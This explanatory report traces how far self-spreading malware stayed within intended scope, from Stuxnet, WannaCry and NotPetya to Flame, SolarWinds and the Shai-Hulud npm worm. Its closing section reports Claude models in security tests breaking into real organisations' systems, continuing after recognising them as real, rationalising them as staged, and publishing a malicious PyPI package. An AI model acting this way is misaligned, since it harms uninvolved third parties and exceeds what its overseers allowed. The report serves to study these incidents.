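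Exposure ended the makers' secrecy and, according to Zetter and Modderkolk, kept Stuxnet from setting the Iranian programme back significantly. It may also have led to deaths. Months after the discovery, an Israeli website reported that Iran had arrested and possibly executed several workers at Natanz because it believed they had helped bring the worm in. Two of Zetter and Modderkolk's intelligence sources confirmed that people had died because of the Stuxnet programme, but did not say whether the Dutch informant was among them.

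## WannaCry and NotPetya: two outbreaks of 2017

WannaCry and NotPetya both spread using EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed, not the worms' makers. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017 along with other NSA hacking tools. WannaCry used it in May and NotPetya in June.

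### The leaked exploit

Halstead and Righetti class EternalBlue as an "elite exploit", meaning one that works without the victim clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control of the computer, and affects widely used software. They estimate that such an exploit costs between $100,000 and $10 million to develop, and they consider developing one by far the hardest step in making a destructive worm.

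The leak probably mattered more to WannaCry's makers than to NotPetya's. Halstead and Righetti attribute WannaCry to North Korea, which they class with teams of about 100 state-level hackers. They give such a team a 33% chance of developing an elite exploit within a year, but think it would almost certainly manage the rest of the worm once it had one. For the exploit, the four cybersecurity experts in their survey gave a median of 27%, and the 13 forecasters gave 70%. For Russia, which made NotPetya and which they class with teams of about 1,000, every group put the chance close to 95%. So the leak may have given North Korea an exploit it could not have made, while it probably saved Russia some money and let it keep its own exploits for spying.

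Microsoft had released a patch before either attack, and EternalBlue worked only on computers without it. A leaked exploit becomes less useful as people install the patch. Halstead and Righetti think a worm that relied on the Shadow Brokers' tools had to be released within about three months to be effective, so anyone who wanted to use the tools had a reason to hurry.

### WannaCry's reach

WannaCry appeared on the morning of Friday 12 May and demanded payment to unlock the files it had encrypted. *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's National Audit Office, put the total at more than 200,000 infected computers in at least 100 countries. Halstead and Righetti use a figure of 230,000 for the first eight hours.

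WannaCry's spread had no evident geographic limit. It passed from one organisation's network to the next and could infect any unpatched computer running Windows 8 or older. About 400 million computers ran those versions, though many had the patch. WannaCry infected 90% of systems at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica.

Whether WannaCry's spread counts as unintended propagation depends on what its makers wanted. Halstead and Righetti distinguish an attacker's aim from its foreseen and unforeseen side effects. They think the aim was apparently to raise money for North Korea, and that the makers foresaw severe economic harm. If the makers were willing to extort money from anyone, their intended scope was the whole world, and hardly any infection fell outside it. But a worm with no geographic limits could have hit China, North Korea's ally and main trading partner.

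The worm particularly harmed the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which the National Audit Office describes as "not the specific target". It locked devices at 34 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services, and at 595 general practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption without an infection, in part because staff had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000.

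Better defences would have prevented much of this. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. NHS Digital, the service's IT body, had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch. It had also inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve. Well-managed firewalls would have protected even the unpatched machines. *NHS cyber attack*, a page from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, quotes the head of the National Audit Office calling WannaCry "relatively unsophisticated". Much of its reach came from the exploit it used and its victims' neglect of security.

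### A kill switch that a stranger could use

Before encrypting a computer's files, WannaCry checked whether a gibberish web address led to a live page. If it did, the worm left the files alone. About seven hours into the outbreak, security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the previously unowned address, and most of the encryption stopped.

The switch acted on the payload more than on the spread. WannaCry continued to infect computers, and where firewalls blocked the switch's address, the worm could not reach the page and kept encrypting files. But the timing made a difference in England. Of the 34 trusts with locked devices, 29 were in the North or in the Midlands and East, where NHS England believes the worm arrived before the switch was on. Kryptos Logic, a security company, claims that the switch averted 14 to 16 million infections, counting repeat infections of the same computer.

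Halstead and Righetti call the switch accidental, but they also say it is unclear why the makers added it. Perhaps the makers wanted some control over the spread. Hutchins has pointed to flaws in the code as signs that the worm got out earlier than its makers intended, in which case the switch may have been left over from unfinished work. If he is right, the outbreak's timing was a mistake, even if the places it spread to were intended. The builders of the Xerox PARC worm sent the stop packet themselves, whereas a stranger stopped WannaCry using the switch its makers had left in the code.

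WannaCry also raised little money. The payment system could not match a ransom to a particular computer, and few victims paid. The worm's accounts received about $250,000, or roughly a dollar for each infected machine, and it is unclear whether North Korea ever cashed any of it. By comparison, North Korea stole $81 million in a targeted attack on Bangladesh's central bank.

### NotPetya and the edges of a company network

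NotPetya also looked like ransomware, but its victims had no way to recover their data. Help Net Security's *UK government officially blames Russia for NotPetya attack* quotes an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which preferred to call the attack destructive. The NCSC said the attackers had put the program into legitimate software used by most of Ukraine's financial and government institutions. The software was M.E.Doc, an accounting package.

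The choice of software suggests that the makers meant the damage to centre on Ukraine, which was then in armed conflict with Russia. Another sign is that NotPetya used EternalBlue only within networks, whereas WannaCry had used it to move between them. Britain's Foreign Office said the primary targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors. The infections fit this aim, as the security company ESET found about 75% of them in Ukraine. An anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security firm put the number of infections there at about 500,000, which would make the worldwide total roughly 670,000. A Ukrainian official said that a tenth of the country's computers failed that day, about half of them beyond repair. NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one bank and 70% at the post office. The Australian Government lists power, airports and the metro among the services it interrupted.

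NotPetya had a scope limit, but only an approximate one. In effect, the worm attacked any network that contained a particular piece of Ukrainian software. That could be the network of a ministry in Kyiv, but it could also be that of a multinational whose Ukrainian office shared a network with its offices in other countries.

The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, and NotPetya spread from there through the company's network. The worm nearly wiped all of Maersk's data, but one backup server in Ghana survived because a blackout had cut its power shortly before. Fortune (2018) reported that Maersk spent up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of PCs and servers, and Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) adds that ports closed worldwide.

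The Independent reported that the worm reached 64 other countries, and that analysts thought Reckitt Benckiser, a British household goods company, had lost up to £100 million. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced the indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers and put the losses of three victims alone at nearly $1 billion. The law firm Willkie (2020) lists the three as Heritage Valley, a hospital system in western Pennsylvania; TNT Express, a FedEx subsidiary; and a large American drug company. The last was probably Merck, which Halstead and Righetti name among the firms that NotPetya hit directly.

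### Error, indifference or punishment

Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and "reckless and indiscriminate". The Foreign Office called its release "reckless" and said the worm's "indiscriminate design caused it to spread further". Russia denied responsibility and, as The Independent reported, pointed out that the worm had hit Russian computers too.

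NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine by choosing where it entered, but the attack can still be called "indiscriminate" because the worm damaged whatever it could reach once it was inside a network. Stuxnet's payload, by contrast, did nothing until it had found particular equipment.

The best evidence that the spread abroad was an error is the harm to Russian companies, since Russian officers had no obvious reason to knowingly damage businesses in their own country. Halstead and Righetti treat that harm as unforeseen, and think a substantial fraction of NotPetya's economic damage may have been accidental. But the attackers were generally careful. WiredGov's *Russian military 'almost certainly' responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018) reproduces the NCSC's finding of "a high level of planning, research and technical capability". Attackers who had studied which accounting software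 Ukrainian institutions used could surely have guessed that some foreign companies in Ukraine used it too. More likely, they underestimated how far the worm would spread from one office computer and how much damage it would do.

The planning fits better with indifference, meaning that the makers knew foreign companies would suffer and did not care enough to prevent it. "Reckless" usually implies such indifference, since it means ignoring a known risk. When the six officers were indicted, John Demers, a senior US justice official, accused Russia of "wantonly causing unprecedented damage to pursue small tactical advantages", according to The Daily Wire. But these are accusations by rival governments, and neither the British nor the American statement of 2018 contains evidence of what the makers expected. Indifference to foreigners also doesn't explain the damage in Russia.

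The third possibility is that Russia wanted to punish companies for doing business in Ukraine. Ashmore, in *Gavin Williamson accuses Russia of 'ripping up rule book' with cyber attacks*, wrote that the attack "also targeted private companies that trade with Ukraine", including Maersk and Reckitt Benckiser. The Foreign Office, in a statement the same day, said only that the worm's design had caused it to spread to other businesses. The list of victims does not reveal the motive, because a worm that enters through Ukrainian accounting software will hit companies with Ukrainian offices whatever its makers intended. The worm also hit Russian businesses and a Pennsylvania hospital system, which would be strange targets for such a punishment. Russia may still have welcomed frightening off foreign investors as a side effect.

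The most likely explanation combines the first two. The makers aimed at Ukraine, accepted some damage to foreign companies, and misjudged how much there would be and where. Halstead and Righetti note that Russia has not released another such worm. The backlash over damage to countries outside the conflict may have deterred it, but Russia may also have lacked a suitable exploit or kept one for espionage.

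### What the outbreaks cost

Halstead and Righetti put the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Both figures are soft, as they acknowledge.

For NotPetya they rely mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, the only one they found that explains its method. The study added up the losses that eight companies outside Ukraine had reported, which came to $1.8 billion. It then compared those companies' customers with similar firms that had no such connection, and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion. In 2017 dollars:

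$1.8 billion + $7.3 billion = $9.1 billion

Some of this was not a loss to the world as a whole, because rival firms picked up some sales and others were only delayed. But the study left out governments and every Ukrainian company. Halstead and Righetti's rough correction for those omissions raises the total to about $17 billion.

Their second method starts from a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, or about $560 million. They use this figure to calculate a cost per infection, adjust it for income per person in each affected country, and estimate a worldwide cost of $2.6 billion. They trust this result less. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" at the time.

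Ukraine's $560 million loss is only about 6% of the total if one adds it to the $9.1 billion that Crosignani and colleagues found elsewhere. The common claim that NotPetya did 80% of its damage in Ukraine, which Axios attributes to ESET, therefore makes more sense as a share of infections. Most of the computers NotPetya hit were in Ukraine, its intended target, but most of the financial losses were in other countries. Ukrainians did not necessarily suffer less, because income per person in the other affected countries was 10 to 20 times higher, as Halstead and Righetti point out, so each dollar lost in Ukraine hurt more.

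They found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's total damage. For an upper bound, they assume that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000, which gives roughly $4 billion for 230,000 infections. The true cost per infection was probably lower, since WannaCry did less damage to each computer and victims could sometimes recover their files. The figure of $1 billion comes from scaling up a published estimate that the attack cost English hospitals £6 million. They have little confidence in it because another method, described in a footnote, gives much higher totals. If WannaCry cost the world economy proportionally as much as it cost the NHS, published estimates of the NHS's losses imply a global total of $4.4 billion to $68 billion.

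Halstead and Righetti also ask how bad the attacks could have been without the kill switch or NotPetya's limit. WannaCry's infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours before Hutchins acted. If that had continued for another t hours, then:

infections = 230,000 × 2^(t/1.2)

In eight more hours the number would have risen to more than 20 million, and after 13 hours the worm would have run out of computers to infect, even if none had the patch. The table shows the results of this method and three others.

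| Basis of the estimate | Worldwide damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for 2 to 13 more hours, with no patch available | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| The world loses the same share of GDP as Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion |
| The world loses the same share of computers as Ukraine reportedly did, at $500 each | $25 billion |
| The insurer Lloyd's scenarios for a global ransomware worm | $85 billion to $193 billion |

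The third result appears to contain an error. It assumes the loss of 100 million computers, which would cost $50 billion at $500 each. Halstead and Righetti think the highest figures are unrealistic, because defenders would have disconnected and patched their machines, and because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work. They settle on roughly $100 billion for the worst case in 2017. If that is about right, NotPetya's limit was worth having even though it failed badly, because a version without it might have done ten times as much damage.

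### Borrowed capability

Russia was the more skilled of the two makers, and its worm, NotPetya, did more damage beyond its intended target. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that NotPetya cost companies outside Ukraine $9.1 billion, more than twice Halstead and Righetti's upper estimate of WannaCry's worldwide damage.

The comparison suggests that a skilled maker with little reason to protect outsiders may not contain its worm, but it doesn't show that skill caused the overspill. WannaCry did less damage largely because of its kill switch, and without it the worm might well have done more damage than NotPetya. WannaCry's payload was also meant to earn money, while NotPetya's was meant to destroy. And North Korea seems to have set no boundary for WannaCry, so it is hard to say that the worm crossed one.

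We can learn more about capability from the exploit's history. The NSA had the tools for at least five years before the Shadow Brokers leaked them, and Halstead and Righetti's list of major worms includes none from those years that used them. Within about two months of the leak, two other states had used EternalBlue in worms that spread around the world. Motive explains part of the difference, because a spy agency wants to go unnoticed. But the leak also gave other states the ability to spread malware with these tools without whatever experience the NSA had in using them.

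This could be called borrowed capability, where an actor gets its reach from someone else's work without gaining the skill to direct or stop the result. North Korea is the clearer example. Its worm reached about 100 countries in a day, but the parts it had to design itself included a payment system that didn't work and a kill switch that anyone could activate. The idea fits Russia less well, because Russia could probably have developed its own exploit and did build in a limit. Its failure looks more like carelessness than lack of skill.

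Releasing a significant worm took more than a borrowed exploit. The Shadow Brokers' tools were public, and Halstead and Righetti think plenty of lone hackers would release a destructive worm if they could. Yet no significant worm using those tools came from a lone hacker or a criminal gang. Gangs may not have wanted the attention, but for most individuals the remaining work was probably too difficult, at least in the few months before patches removed the opportunity.

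AI could make that work easier and supply the exploit. Halstead and Righetti asked survey respondents to suppose that AI models enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, although the survey had at most 21 respondents. Halstead and Righetti add that AI could reduce the coding errors that would otherwise limit a worm's damage. WannaCry stopped when it did because of what they regard as such an error, so a more competent attacker using the same exploit might have done more harm.

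## Operations that stayed contained, and the record of worms since 1998

The Morris worm, Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya are famous because they spread so far. Outsiders would have had little reason to notice a program that reached only its target. A history drawn from famous worms therefore tends to make containment look harder than it is.

### How far the famous cases can mislead

The size of this bias depends on how often outsiders discover each kind of operation. Let p be the true share of operations that escape their intended scope, a the chance that outsiders discover an escaped one, and b the chance that they discover a contained one. Then:

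share of known operations that escaped = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If 10% of operations escape, and outsiders discover 90% of those but only 10% of the rest, half of all known operations will be escapes. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows what share of contained operations outsiders discover. That share is probably lowest for skilled makers, who are better at hiding, so the bias toward escapes in the known cases may be largest for the group that matters most here.

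A program called fast16 suggests how low b can be. SentinelLABS's *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026) describes a self-spreading program from 2005 that tampered with the results of engineering and physics calculations. Somebody uploaded its main file to a public malware-scanning service nearly a decade ago, and almost no antivirus product flagged it. The name also appeared in the Shadow Brokers' 2017 leak, beside the words "Nothing to see here – carry on". Even so, nobody published an analysis of fast16 for about 20 years. This doesn't prove that it was contained, because SentinelLABS gives no count of infected machines and the program could have spread well beyond its target without anyone recognising it.

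Developers of AI agents can avoid some of this problem by searching all their transcripts, as Anthropic did after its first incidents. No complete public record of state hacking exists, so the next best method is to find operations that apparently stayed within bounds and ask what kept them there.

### The argument that cyber weapons can be precise

Bellovin, Landau and Lin (2017) make the best case for skilled containment in *Limiting the Undesired Impact of Cyber Weapons*. They reject the common belief that cyber weapons are inherently indiscriminate, which would make them unlawful in war. They call a weapon "targetable" if the attacker can direct it at designated targets and it does little significant harm to anyone else.

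A precise cyberattack takes both good design and good intelligence about the target. The weapon has to check where it is before it acts. Ideally, the attacker knows the serial numbers of the target's components and the weapon can read them. The attacker also has to know what else depends on the target. If a foreign ministry's mail server also handles mail for the health ministry, an attack on the server will harm both ministries, however reliably the weapon identifies the machine. Bellovin, Landau and Lin think that a precise cyberattack usually needs considerably more intelligence than a precise physical one.

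Their main examples are the attacks on Estonia, Georgia, the Natanz plant and Sony. They write that none of these did significant damage beyond its target. The attackers in Estonia and Georgia flooded networks with traffic, which does not copy itself to new victims. At Sony, the attackers spent months exploring the network and choosing systems by hand, although they used a worm to destroy the disks. Another example is Shamoon, which erased disks at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. It stayed inside the company because it spread through shared network drives.

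Stuxnet counts as a success on this list because Bellovin, Landau and Lin judge containment by damage. It would be a failure if they judged by the number of computers infected. They do require that a weapon's method of spreading not seriously disrupt bystanders, a test they think Stuxnet passes and the Morris worm fails. But they picked attacks that had stayed targeted in order to explain why, so their examples show that skilled makers can confine damage, not how often they do. They were also writing before WannaCry and NotPetya.

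Bellovin, Landau and Lin say that a precise weapon can do harm later if somebody copies it. They advise makers to disguise the code and, once the weapon has served its purpose, to consider disclosing the flaws it used so that potential victims can patch them. *A review of Bellovin/Landau/Lin's paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016), a blog post about an earlier draft, objected that the conclusions about proliferation lacked historical support. EternalBlue has since provided some support, although other states obtained it through a leak and not because a victim had recovered it.

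The same post criticized the draft for putting spying tools and destructive tools in one category. The criticism is fair when testing the argument, because Flame and SolarWinds, the two best-known cases of apparent restraint since Stuxnet, were both spying operations. A spy who is discovered loses access, so spies have a reason to limit spread even if they don't care about bystanders.

### Flame's human operators

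Flame was a large set of spying tools that recorded conversations, captured screens and copied documents, mostly in the Middle East. Kaspersky Lab's *The Flame*, published when Flame was discovered in May 2012, reported that it could copy itself across a local network or onto removable drives, but apparently only when its operators told it to. Most of its infection routines also counted their attacks and stopped at a set number. The operators seemed to infect several dozen computers at a time, study what they had collected, remove Flame from the computers that didn't interest them and start again.

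In *Flame*, Schneier (2012) was certain that the malware's makers had avoided automatic spreading to improve their targeting and stay hidden for longer. Flame was in use by March 2010 at the latest, more than two years before Kaspersky Lab announced it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, cites an antivirus researcher who said that Flame had turned up in 2010 and 2011 but that nobody had recognised it as a threat.

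Estimates of Flame's reach vary. Kaspersky Lab's *Full Analysis of Flame's Command & Control servers* found that 5,377 internet addresses had contacted one server in about a week, 93% of them in Iran or Sudan. Because the operators had several servers, the company thought the total number of victims probably exceeded 10,000. It later estimated about half that number. Addresses are only a rough guide to the number of infected computers, since one computer can use several addresses and many computers can share one.

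The later estimate comes from a comparison that Kaspersky Lab made in autumn 2012 of programs it had linked to one another:

| Program | Purpose | Estimated infections |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Sabotage | More than 300,000 |
| Gauss | Spying | About 10,000 |
| Flame | Spying | 5,000 to 6,000 |
| Duqu | Spying | 50 to 60 |
| miniFlame | Spying | 50 to 60 |

The Stuxnet figure is three times what Symantec counted, but even by Symantec's count, Stuxnet infected at least 16 times as many computers as Flame. A difference in skill poorly explains this gap. The first version of Stuxnet that Kaspersky Lab dates to 2009 contained a module built on the Flame platform, so the two groups of developers had worked together.

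The way the programs had to operate explains more. Stuxnet had to work on computers with no internet connection, where nobody could give it orders. Flame reported to servers, and people decided what it should do next. Flame's makers could therefore wait until after release to decide much of its scope, which Robert Morris could not do with his worm.

Calling Flame "contained" is still generous. Outsiders don't know whom its operators meant to spy on, and the victims included private individuals and educational institutions. The operators infected computers first and assessed them afterwards, so Flame was bound to reach some they had no use for.

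Control also depended on servers that the operators did not always manage well. They locked themselves out of one, leaving stolen files behind. On the same server, a wrong folder name in a scheduled task kept a cleanup program from running. These mistakes didn't cause an outbreak, perhaps because Flame spread only when the operators ordered it to. They would have been more dangerous with a worm that kept spreading until it received a command to stop.

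### SolarWinds and the unused backdoors

In 2020, Russian state hackers hid a backdoor in an update to network-management software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. SolarWinds told regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed the update. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the hackers went on to compromise. Together, these make up about 0.6% of 18,000, but the true share may be somewhat higher because 18,000 is an upper limit.

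The number was small because the hackers deliberately disabled almost all of their backdoors without ever using them, as Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Responsible Cyber Offense*. The paper contrasts this with a campaign against Microsoft Exchange email servers a few months later, which the White House blamed on Chinese government operatives. Those hackers put backdoors on any vulnerable server they could find, at least ten times as many as in the Russian operation, and protected them with easily guessed passwords. This left tens of thousands of networks open to ransomware gangs.

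NotPetya is a closer comparison to the SolarWinds operation. Russian intelligence services carried out both, and both began with an altered version of legitimate software. NotPetya then spread and destroyed data automatically. The SolarWinds update carried the backdoor to thousands of customers, but the hackers chose which of them to pursue. Skilled Russian teams therefore started in much the same way but produced one of the most selective operations on record and one of the least selective. The teams had different aims and automated different amounts of the work.

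The SolarWinds hack also burdened customers the hackers did not spy on. Bellovin, Landau and Lin note that the standard advice after any break-in is to wipe the affected computers and reinstall everything, whether or not the intruder damaged any files. A company that found the altered update on its network had to investigate even if the hackers had never looked at that network. If the intended scope was the hundred or so organisations the hackers wanted to spy on, the update reached far beyond it, much as Stuxnet did on its way to Natanz.

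Adams and colleagues' general lesson about automation is that "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm" in almost all cases. They mean a worm with clear boundaries, a kill switch that its operator can use at any time, and the ability to recognise prohibited targets. This advice for responsible states doesn't predict what capable states will build, as the Exchange campaign shows. Stuxnet spread widely despite having several of these features.

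### Seventeen worms

A longer list of cases might reduce reliance on a few famous ones. Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent, has compiled a list of the costliest cyber events since 1998, and Halstead and Righetti use the 17 worms in the 2024 version. An event qualifies if it affected a "significant" number of companies and some public source claims that it did more than $800 million of damage. Johansmeyer told Halstead and Righetti that more than ten companies would plausibly count as significant and more than 25 definitely would.

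Thirteen of the worms appeared between 1999 and 2004. Only four have appeared since: Storm Worm in 2007, Conficker in 2008, and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. The rate fell from nearly two a year in 1998–2004 to about one every five years in 2005–2023. The makers changed too:

| Probable maker | 1998–2004 | 2005–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual hacker | 8 | 0 |
| Team of about ten experienced hackers | 1 | 2 |
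| State | 0 | 2 |
| Unknown | 4 | 0 |

Halstead and Righetti mark five of the eight attributions to individuals as uncertain. Some of those individuals may have been professionals, since the category covers everyone from hobbyists up. The broad pattern is probably right, but it is based on three firm attributions to individuals.

This list cannot correct for selection and makes the problem worse, because it includes only worms that caused widespread damage, which excludes every contained worm. Halstead and Righetti also removed Stuxnet, for which Johansmeyer had given a figure of $2.9 billion, because they could not find the figure's source and doubted that the worm met the threshold. The list also omits at least one destructive accident, Blaster, a 2003 worm that Bellovin, Landau and Lin blame for disrupting a railway's signals and an airline's check-in system.

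The list can still show that skilled makers sometimes lose control. Conficker infected about 10 million computers, and the Ukrainian cybercrime group behind it had not meant it to spread so far. Its spread attracted so much attention from security researchers that the worm became "too hot to use", and the group never launched a major attack with it.

### Doubts about the damage figures

The dataset lists $67 billion in damage for MyDoom, which infected roughly 500,000 computers in 2004, or about $134,000 per computer. That is many times the cost of a NotPetya infection on Halstead and Righetti's estimates, even though NotPetya wiped its victims' data and MyDoom mainly sent email and recruited computers for attacks on websites. SoBig, another email worm, is listed at $65 billion. Together the two account for more than 40% of the $310.4 billion total for 21 events that Johansmeyer reported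 in War on the Rocks.

Johansmeyer (2026) shares these doubts. In *Rewriting History*, he expands the dataset to 24 events and reports finding 93 estimates in 20 sources, many of them popular list articles that give no method. Ten events had only a single estimate or several identical ones, which may all come from the same source.

Errors of this kind can determine whether a worm is on the list. Johansmeyer treated the FBI's estimate of $80 million for the 1999 Melissa worm as an outlier. At 3% annual inflation, the rate he used in War on the Rocks, that is about $170 million in 2025 dollars. If the FBI was right, Melissa falls far short of the threshold.

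Halstead and Righetti trust the trend more than the totals because they see no reason why exaggeration should have been worse in one period than another. Separate counts of infected computers also confirm that many early worms were very large. The trend has continued. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* lists four new events after May 2023, and none was a worm. Three were attacks on the MOVEit file-transfer software and the companies Change Healthcare and CDK, and the fourth was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike.

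### Why fewer worms need not mean more restraint

Defences improved over the same period, which would have produced the same pattern of outbreaks even if nobody had become more careful. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that amateurs cause outbreaks and professionals avoid them.

Ten of the 13 early worms spread at least partly by email. Microsoft introduced a new email filter in 2003, and by 2004 it was blocking more than 90% of unwanted messages. Microsoft also began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, explicitly because of worms. The next year it changed the default settings for patching Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%.

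As a result, writing a successful worm took much more work. ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million computers in 2000. Calleja and colleagues, in a study cited by Halstead and Righetti, estimated that it took two person-weeks to write. Across their whole sample of malware, the average rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya each needed at least a person-year of state-level skill. When a successful worm takes this much work, most will have skilled makers, whether or not those makers care about bystanders.

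There is some separate evidence on attitudes. Halstead and Righetti estimated the chance that at least one actor of each type would be willing, within a year, to release a worm that destroys data if it were able to. They also asked four cybersecurity experts and 13 forecasters, whose median answers appear beside their own:

| Type of actor | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
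| Individual hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of 10 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State team of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State team of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

All three columns fall as skill rises, but at different rates. Halstead and Righetti attribute the decline mostly to incentives rather than technical competence. Organised criminals fear prosecution, and states fear diplomatic trouble or damage to their own allies. A state can also use the same exploit for spying, which other governments largely tolerate.

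The percentages also exaggerate the difference between one hobbyist and one state team, because there are far more hobbyists. If a group has N members and each has an independent chance q of being willing, then:

chance that at least one is willing = 1 − (1 − q)^N

With 10,000 hobbyists and q = 0.05%, the result is 99%. With ten state teams and q = 0.4%, it is 4%. Each state team in this invented example is eight times as willing as each hobbyist, yet the group totals match the first column of the table. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that their measure depends on group size and that a separate figure for group size might have been better.

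### Self-spreading code in package registries

Worms have since returned through public package registries, where the improvements of 2003 and 2004 offer little protection. Programmers build most software from ready-made packages, which they download from these registries and largely take on trust. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for the JavaScript language. It stole developers' passwords and access keys and used them to publish infected versions of those developers' packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages.

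A second version in November infected several hundred more packages. The security company Wiz found data it had stolen in more than 25,000 public code repositories belonging to about 350 users. Both versions were evidently built mainly to steal credentials, but the November version could also delete a developer's files if it failed to steal anything or spread further.

Neither version appears to have limited whom it infected, so, as with WannaCry, it is hard to say that any infection was outside the intended scope. The worm's creators were more clearly careless towards others, because both versions posted stolen secrets where other criminals could collect them. Shai-Hulud may never appear in Johansmeyer's dataset, which requires a published damage estimate of at least $800 million. But it did not need an exploit like EternalBlue, so the long decline in major worms may partly reflect how hard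 it was to attack Windows and email, and may be weaker evidence about software that spreads by other routes.

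## Claude models that reached real systems during security tests

In 2026 Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry during a test that Anthropic thought was sealed off from the internet. Shai-Hulud also involved a package registry, though a different one, and its makers wanted it to spread. Three other Claude models broke into real organisations' computers in similar tests. Anthropic first blamed the incidents mainly on a badly configured test, but six weeks later it concluded that the models had also behaved badly.

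### A test with the internet left on

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Each exercise had a fictional scenario and a target machine, and the model could choose its own method of attack. Anthropic believed, and told the models in every prompt, that they had no internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other, and machines in the exercise had a live connection. Axios later corrected its story to make clear that the models had not "escaped" their test environment.

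None of the prompts listed the systems in scope, so the exercises had no clear scope limit. They also had no working barrier, and the statement about the network was false. That statement may have done more harm than saying nothing, because it implied that anything a model could reach was part of the exercise. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing company website was weak evidence that the company existed.

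The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do unaided. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Stan (2026) points out in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the same partner built all four evaluations. The four incidents are therefore weak evidence about how often test environments fail in general.

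### Three attacks that followed a failed task

Anthropic's fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), appeared on 9 September and added the earliest case. In January, a partly trained version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it. It tried to quit seven more times.

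Between those attempts it kept looking for the flag, and found a machine belonging to an unrelated third party. It mistook the machine for part of the exercise and gained administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to access, and read one person's private information. About 1% of its reasoning passages mentioned that it might be attacking an outsider, but it didn't stop until it had used up its token budget.

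Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After more than 1,800 actions without success, it searched more widely and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It made the same mistake in four runs. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model downloaded the email addresses of the application's users, read chat histories, deleted an account and continued until the company's system stopped responding. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

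The model also found accounts on the real site with names a contestant might choose, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them. If so, the intrusion in one run may have made the site look more like part of the exercise to the model in the next run.

The internal research model lost its target because the test environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet. It used about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) considering whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It then assumed that computers with addresses near its old target's were targets for other contestants. It broke into one company's system, downloaded files and installed a script to control the system remotely. About 470 actions after it began breaking in, it recognised the company's name, declared the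 company out of scope and ended the attack.

### Mythos 5 and the package

Mythos 5's task was to hack a fictional company. It reached the real internet after about 30 actions, and within another 40 it had settled on a plan to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The package's intended target was the fictional company's computers.

Soon afterwards, the model noted that PyPI's defences seemed "like the REAL internet", and reasoned that publishing the package there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the systems were staged. Anthropic gives two of the model's reasons: it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it thought the systems' date of 2026 showed that they were fake.

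Mythos 5 needed more than 1,300 further actions to get the package published. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to spend, which Anthropic considers unlikely to be part of a capture-the-flag exercise. The package was public for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems that the model had not chosen installed and ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages in isolated environments to check for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The model described the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

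PyPI's automated security systems stopped the spread by removing the package. The model was preparing another package when its session timed out, so it did not choose to end the attack.

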